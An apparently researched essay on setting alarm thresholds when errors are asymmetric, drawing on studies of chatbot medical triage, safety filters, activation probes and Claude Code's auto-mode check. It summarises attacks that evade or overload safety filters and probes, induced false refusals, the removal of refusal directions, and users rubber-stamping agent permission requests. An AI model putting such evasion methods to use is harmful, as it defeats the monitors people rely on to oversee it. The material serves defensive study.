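In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) gave the ChatGPT Health vignettes to newer models, excluding vignettes where either urgent or emergency care was acceptable. ChatGPT Health had caught 48% of emergencies and needlessly sent about 10% of other patients to the emergency department. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94–100% and needlessly sent 12–28%. The newer models therefore lean towards false alarms when deciding whether a patient needs emergency care.

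Yamin and colleagues attribute much of ChatGPT Health's under-triage to a high cut-off for calling a case an emergency, as if the tool were trying to avoid needless referrals. GPT-5-mini, which reportedly runs the service, ranked the cases well when asked for probabilities, with an AUC of at least 0.95. If the scores for emergencies and other cases have equal spreads, a model with that AUC should catch about 85% of emergencies at a 10% false-alarm rate. A high cut-off therefore can't explain why the tool caught only 48%, and Yamin and colleagues acknowledge a gap of this kind. The tool caught 27 of 32 ketoacidosis cases (84%), so most of the shortfall comes from the disputed asthma scenario.

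Newer models still under-triage some serious cases in free text. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026), respiratory doctors graded chatbots' answers to 150 patient questions. Of the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. In *ELICITED* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 made fewer under-triage errors of two or more levels than several open-weight models. Their stated confidence was also lower when they severely under-triaged a patient, which could help a system decide when to involve a person.

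On CARE-Bench, which scores open-ended replies from 11 models, over-triage was more common than under-triage overall. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented cut Claude Haiku 4.5's over-triage rate from 41.5% to 22.2% but raised its under-triage rate from 5.2% to 14.8%. Models given this instruction also tended to recommend care too early. When the right response was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of their replies did so.

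These tests use different scales and cases, but their results are broadly consistent for mild problems, for which chatbots tend to recommend more urgent care than needed. Results for emergencies vary much more, with measured under-triage rates ranging from almost zero to about half, depending on the model, the case and the form of the answer.

*Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* (Harada, 2026) found that, in every condition, at least 99.7% of GPT-4o mini's responses to urgent cases under-triaged them, and none of its responses to mild cases over-triaged them. It usually recommended self-care for a sudden severe headache. But the prompt told this small, older model to behave like a layperson, so it may have predicted what an ordinary person would do instead of giving advice. The scoring also made over-triage hard to detect, because it accepted any recommendation for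 a mild case short of the emergency department or an ambulance.

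## Setting alarm thresholds when errors lean one way

Newer models catch more of the emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed, but they also send more people to the emergency department unnecessarily. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common emergencies are and how much worse it is to miss one than to send someone in needlessly. The same two factors determine the best cut-off for any alarm, and manipulation can make that cut-off a bad choice.

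### The cheapest cut-off

Suppose a case has a probability p of being harmful, a false alarm costs C_FA and a miss (a false clearance) costs C_miss. Flagging the case costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average, because the flag is a mistake only if the case is harmless. Letting it pass costs p × C_miss on average. Flagging is therefore cheaper when:

p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

This is a special case of the principle in Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) of choosing the answer with the lowest expected cost. The special case assumes that correct decisions cost nothing.

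In an invented example of the rule, a detector scores 10,000 cases, of which 200 are harmful. Harmless cases score 0 on average and harmful ones 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d' = 2. A miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, so the detector should flag any case with a probability of harm above 1/51, or about 2%.

That break-even probability is equivalent to odds of 1:50. Before scoring, the odds of harm are 200 to 9,800, or 1:49. A score of x multiplies those odds by e^(2x − 2), the ratio of the two bell curves' heights at x, so they reach 1:50 at a score of 0.99.

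| Policy | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 200 | 0 | 98.0% | 10,000 |
| Flag everything | 0 | 9,800 | 2.0% | 9,800 |
| Flag if harm is more likely than not | 166 | 16 | 98.2% | 8,290 |
| Flag if the probability of harm is above 2% | 31 | 1,579 | 83.9% | 3,140 |

The most accurate policy misses 83% of the harmful cases. The policy with the lowest total loss makes almost nine times as many mistakes, but most of them are minor. Losses here and below come from unrounded counts.

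### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2% of cases given a probability of 2% really are harmful. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, point out that a model can be badly calibrated away from the cut-off and still support the best decisions, as long as it puts cases on the correct side of it.

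Overconfidence can put cases on the wrong side of the cut-off. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives a medical-screening example in which a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is one-third. A patient with a 40% risk should be flagged, but a model that triples the log-odds outputs 23%, so the patient is missed. Low cut-offs are especially vulnerable to this error. In the 10,000-case example, the same model would turn a true risk of 4% into 0.007%, far below the 2% cut-off.

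The probabilities also become wrong when harm becomes more or less common. Flores and colleagues note that developers often train medical models on more balanced data than the models receive in use. If the balance is the only difference, multiplying the model's odds by the new odds of harm and dividing by the old ones corrects the probabilities. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases would report a 50% risk for a case whose true risk in the example is 2%. Someone who forgot the correction and flagged every case with a reported risk above 2% would raise about 8,140 false alarms.

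### Capping one error rate

Often nobody can say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. The alternative, known as the Neyman–Pearson approach, is to cap one error rate and make the other as low as possible. Capping false alarms at 1% in the example moves the cut-off to 2.33, which gives 98 false alarms and 126 misses. That cut-off would be the best choice only if a miss were about 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so a cap still implies a relative weight for the two errors, even if nobody has stated it.

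Even a 1% false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026) gives the example of an email filter that, at that rate, sends 500 legitimate messages a day to human analysts.

In *LLM Representations for Enhanced Asymmetric Error Classification*, Chaudhary, Vega and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Llama Guard 3 8B, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content. They set the cut-off to keep misses at or below 10%. Llama Guard itself missed 46% of unsafe replies and flagged 4% of safe ones, while the new classifier missed 9% and flagged 29%. Those rates imply that d', which measures how well a classifier separates unsafe replies from safe ones, hardly changed (1.85 to 1.89), while the criterion fell from +0.8 to −0.4. The new classifier therefore missed fewer unsafe replies almost entirely because it flagged replies more readily.

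The method should leave the true rate above the cap no more than 5% of the time. But in six of 12 tests, the measured rate was above 10%, reaching 14% in one. Sampling error could explain some of these results. Another reason may be that many cases came from the same question, so they were not independent.

*ConformalGuard* uses another method to fix a false-alarm cap before deployment. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, which roughly means that new harmless cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the cut-off. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) notes that controlling false positives does not limit the rate at which unsafe cases get through. If an attacker lowers the scores of the harmful cases in the example by one standard deviation, the 1% cap still holds, but misses rise from 126 to 182 out of 200.

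### Shifts that a new cut-off can and cannot undo

Returning to the cheapest cut-off, 0.99, suppose that a manipulation moves scores by one standard deviation:

| Change in scores | Cut-off | Misses | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 31 | 1,579 | 3,140 |
| All cases lowered | 0.99 (unchanged) | 99 | 228 | 5,190 |
| All cases lowered | −0.01 (best) | 31 | 1,579 | 3,140 |
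| Only harmful cases lowered | 0.99 (unchanged) | 99 | 1,579 | 6,540 |
| Only harmful cases lowered | 0.48 (best) | 60 | 3,094 | 6,110 |
| Only harmless cases raised | 0.99 (unchanged) | 31 | 4,940 | 6,500 |
| Only harmless cases raised | 1.48 (best) | 60 | 3,094 | 6,110 |

When every score falls by one, harmful cases are still as easy to tell from harmless ones as before, and lowering the cut-off by one restores the original errors exactly. When only the harmful scores fall, d' drops from 2 to 1, and the best new cut-off removes only about 430 of the extra 3,400 in cost.

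The operator also has to know which shift has happened. Lowering the threshold by one when only the harmful scores have fallen gives a loss of about 6,500, hardly better than leaving it unchanged. Lowering it when no scores have fallen gives a loss of 5,160. Changing the threshold can therefore correct for a known, uniform shift, but not for one that targets the harmful cases. Against a targeted shift, the detector needs better evidence, for example from removing the misleading text or checking each claim separately, as Liu and Gao did with code.

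### Why clean-data cut-offs mislead

Real detectors show both kinds of shift. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each probe's cut-off using ordinary requests and short, plain attack requests, then tested it on other material. Two of the probes had similar error rates on short prompts but failed in opposite directions on prompts of up to a million tokens:

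| Probe | Short: false alarms | Short: misses | Long: false alarms | Long: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention-weighted average | 0.3% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Sum of highest scores | 1.1% | 9.5% | 82.1% | 0.0% |

The first probe averages scores across the prompt, so a short harmful request within a long prompt has little effect on the score. The second adds up the highest scores, and a long harmless prompt probably contains more words that happen to score high. In each probe, the scores of harmful and harmless prompts seem to have shifted in the same direction, so a separate cut-off for long prompts might correct some of the errors.

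Disguised attacks are a different problem because they change only the harmful requests. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments missed 8.6% of short, plain attacks. It missed 42.5% when a language model rewrote the attacks as stories, but only 2.4% when the attacks used well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), so some disguises made an attack easier to spot.

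Accuracy alone doesn't show which way a system's errors lean. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) found that a classifier sorting prompts into safe ones and 13 kinds of risk fell from 79% accuracy on plain prompts to 59% on adversarial ones, but those figures don't show which errors increased.

AUC can completely hide the damage because it measures only how well a detector ranks cases. In the example, lowering every score leaves the AUC at 0.92, but the cost at the old cut-off rises by 65%. A figure such as "detection at 1% false alarms" has the same weakness if the researcher calculates it on the attacked data, because the researcher is then choosing a new cut-off using labels the operator won't have.

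A useful report would keep the deployed system's cut-off and give the miss rate and false-alarm rate under three conditions: no manipulation, manipulation meant to hide harm, and manipulation meant to make harmless cases look harmful. It would also give the system's sensitivity (how well it separates harmful from harmless cases) in each condition, to show whether a new cut-off could help.

### Harm and frequency

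Which error to guard against depends first on how much harm each one does and how often each kind of case arises. In triage, a missed emergency usually does far more harm than a needless visit, but there may be many more chances to make the second mistake. In the example, a single miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, yet the two rates matter almost equally, because one more percentage point on the miss rate adds 100 units of harm and one more on the false-alarm rate adds 98.

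This explains why Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary requests ten times as heavily as misses. They gave the rate of false alarms on ordinary requests a weight of 50, the rate of misses a weight of 5, and the rate of false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks a weight of 2. Because attacks are rare, a single miss changes the miss rate far more than a single false alarm changes the false alarm rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, these weights imply that a single miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a single false alarm on an ordinary request.

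The same arithmetic applies to Claude Code's "auto mode", in which an automatic check replaces the user's approval of each action. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter wrongly blocks 8.5% of real actions by employees and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower review of whatever the filter blocks cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the review is worthwhile unless a miss is more than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm. The 780 figure is rough because the miss rates come from only 52 dangerous actions.

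### Who gains, who notices and what can be undone

The share of harmful cases can change if somebody profits from an error. Once authors learn that a hidden instruction gets a paper accepted, more papers will contain one. A cut-off based on last year's frequencies will then be too high, and the new cases will be the ones the detector handles worst.

Errors that nobody notices also last longer. Users can complain when a system wrongly refuses a request, but a security flaw it wrongly approves may stay in a program for years. False alarms can go unnoticed too, as when a grader rejects a right answer during training and nobody contests the decision.

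Reversibility limits how much harm an error can do. Claude Code's automatic check does not review edits to files inside the project, since the user can inspect and undo them. In a later study of the check, Anthropic graded the harm in past sessions from 0, for a fully reversible action such as overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. False alarms are often reversible too. When the check blocks an action, the agent usually finds another way, so a false alarm typically leads to one retry.

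### Attackers who want false alarms

Some attackers, such as competitors or vandals, might want a service to reject its own customers. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short, harmless-looking text that would make a safety filter block legitimate requests. About 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of them. The attacker has to get this text into users' prompts, for instance by tampering with a template on their computers, and this version of the attack also requires access to the filter's parameters. In a different attack, fine-tuning a ChatGPT model on 20 corrupted examples made it refuse 78% of requests.

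A false refusal may not look like a refusal. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes attacks that make systems answer with caveats, requests for clarification or accounts of conflicting sources, and users may not realise that anything is wrong.

Lowering an alarm threshold to catch attacks that hide harm makes it easier for other attacks to cause false alarms, because harmless cases then need a smaller push to cross it. The operator of a hospital chatbot may reasonably fear blocked requests more than the operator of a public chatbot.

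### When flagged queries cost the attacker more

An alarm can also cause trouble for the person who sets it off. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) argued that flagged queries are worse for attackers than queries the system lets through, since a flag can trigger extra checks. People designing earlier attacks had counted all queries equally.

Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2026), in *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry*, designed attacks for any ratio between the two costs. If a flagged query costs c and an unflagged one costs 1, the attacker's total is:

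total cost = c × flagged queries + unflagged queries

The 2025 preprint of this work, *Rewriting the Budget*, gives the example of a social network that suspends an account after about ten flagged posts. In a standard attack on the network's image filter, about half the posts are flagged, so the attacker loses the account after 20 posts. Earlier "stealthy" attacks drew fewer flags but needed about a million unflagged posts for every 100 flagged ones. Because of daily posting limits, that would take about 400 accounts.

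An ordinary search for the boundary between flagged and unflagged images tests the midpoint each time. To trigger fewer flags, Salmani and colleagues tested points closer to the unflagged side, by an amount that depends on c. They also moved the attack's other test images towards that side. When each flagged query counted as 100 or 1,000 unflagged ones, this second change alone made the alterations to the image roughly 40% smaller in most comparisons, for the same weighted total of queries. When each counted as 2 or 5, the gains were modest.

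Penalties for flagged queries therefore still make attacks harder, but less so than a defender would calculate from the older methods. They also make false alarms more harmful. With a 1% false-alarm rate and suspension after ten flags, an honest user would lose their account after about 1,000 posts.

### Operators who stop heeding alarms

An alarm prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks, researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

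The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it leaves out false alarms. The decline within sessions is better evidence that frequent alarms make people less attentive, although testers who had seen 50 requests may have differed in other ways from those who had seen few.

Operators' inattention changes which cut-off is best. In the 10,000-case example, the cut-off with the lowest expected loss produces about 1,750 alarms, one in ten of them correct. If operators acted on only 13.6% of the correct alarms, about 177 harmful cases would still get through. The 1% cap produces about 170 alarms, 43% of them correct. If operators acted on 90% of those correct alarms, 133 harmful cases would get through. The stricter cut-off would then prevent more harm, although the detector would miss four times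 as many harmful cases.

Fewer alarms might not restore attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval and 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people do scrutinise some requests, but plans also differ in content from permission requests, and users may have more preferences about them.

### Moving a model's threshold for acting

Developers can sometimes move a cut-off inside the model. In October 2026, Dong and colleagues did this for models deciding whether an action is warranted. They asked simple questions, such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry or dangerously wet room. They used the answers to find a direction in the model's internal activity that separated "yes" from "no", then added that direction while the model answered other questions.

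On a test of when to call an external tool, this change raised Mistral-24B's share of calls from 37% to 55% and lowered its criterion from +0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by 3.2 points. Sensitivity (d') stayed stable partly because the researchers chose the strength of the change from settings that kept d' within 25% of its original value. The direction moved 11 of 16 models significantly towards acting, but only four passed both controls. One control compared the direction with random directions, and the other removed its overlap with directions for refusal, sycophancy and engagement.

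Dong and colleagues then trained four models to imitate their own altered answers, which made the change permanent. Sensitivity did not change significantly, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for two of the models. All four had been too reluctant to act, and their accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by one to five points. The shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Accuracy improved where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where it had been too ready to act, accuracy usually stayed level or fell by up to four points, but in one case it fell by about ten.

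A developer therefore needs to know which way a model leans before correcting it. Adding the direction to make five models readier to act reduced balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When the researchers used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose whether to add or subtract the direction, and how strongly, balanced accuracy fell in only one combination. Adding a constant to one answer's score worked as well in 19 of 20 combinations.

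Training on the correct answers also raised sensitivity, and accuracy on new questions of the same kind rose by 17 to 24 points, but that gain did not carry over to the other benchmarks. The experiments did not include attacks, so they cannot show whether a shifted criterion would stay shifted under attack.

### Designs that fail towards refusal

A system fails closed if it refuses when part of it breaks down, and fails open if it lets everything through. The choice matters when an attacker can cause the breakdown. *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that attackers can overload an agent's safety filter with material that makes it reason at great length. Harmful actions can then pass if the system fails open.

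After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode passes control to the user, or ends the process if no user is present. This stops an agent from trying actions until one gets through, but anyone who could trigger three false alarms in a row could also halt the work.

Designers can also make caution the default during training. Kang and colleagues chose a loss whose best constant guess was to abstain. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, instead gave models several independent ways to refuse. They found that removing one direction from a model's internal activity was often enough to stop it refusing harmful requests, and that six kinds of jailbreak all weakened this direction. Their training method finds the direction, removes it and teaches the model to refuse without it. It then finds the next direction, removes both and trains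 the model again, repeating this process for ten rounds.

Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with about 28% for the original models and 2.1–11.1% for four other defences. The difference from the best of those four was not statistically significant. One attack still succeeded 21.5% of the time against Gemma2-9B.

The retrained models complied with 88.5% of harmless requests on average, down from about 95%. Nearly all of the loss was on requests that merely sound dangerous, where compliance fell from 92% to 80%, and from 72% to 46% for Llama2-7B. Each of these figures comes from only 50 requests per model. The training had also included other requests from the same collection, so the loss could be larger on unfamiliar ones.

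A model that can refuse in several ways may also be provoked into refusing in several ways. Coalson and Hong added the ten learned directions, one at a time, to Llama3-8B's internal activity, and three of them each reduced its compliance with harmless requests to below 10%. Nobody has tested whether an attacker could produce the same effect with a prompt instead.
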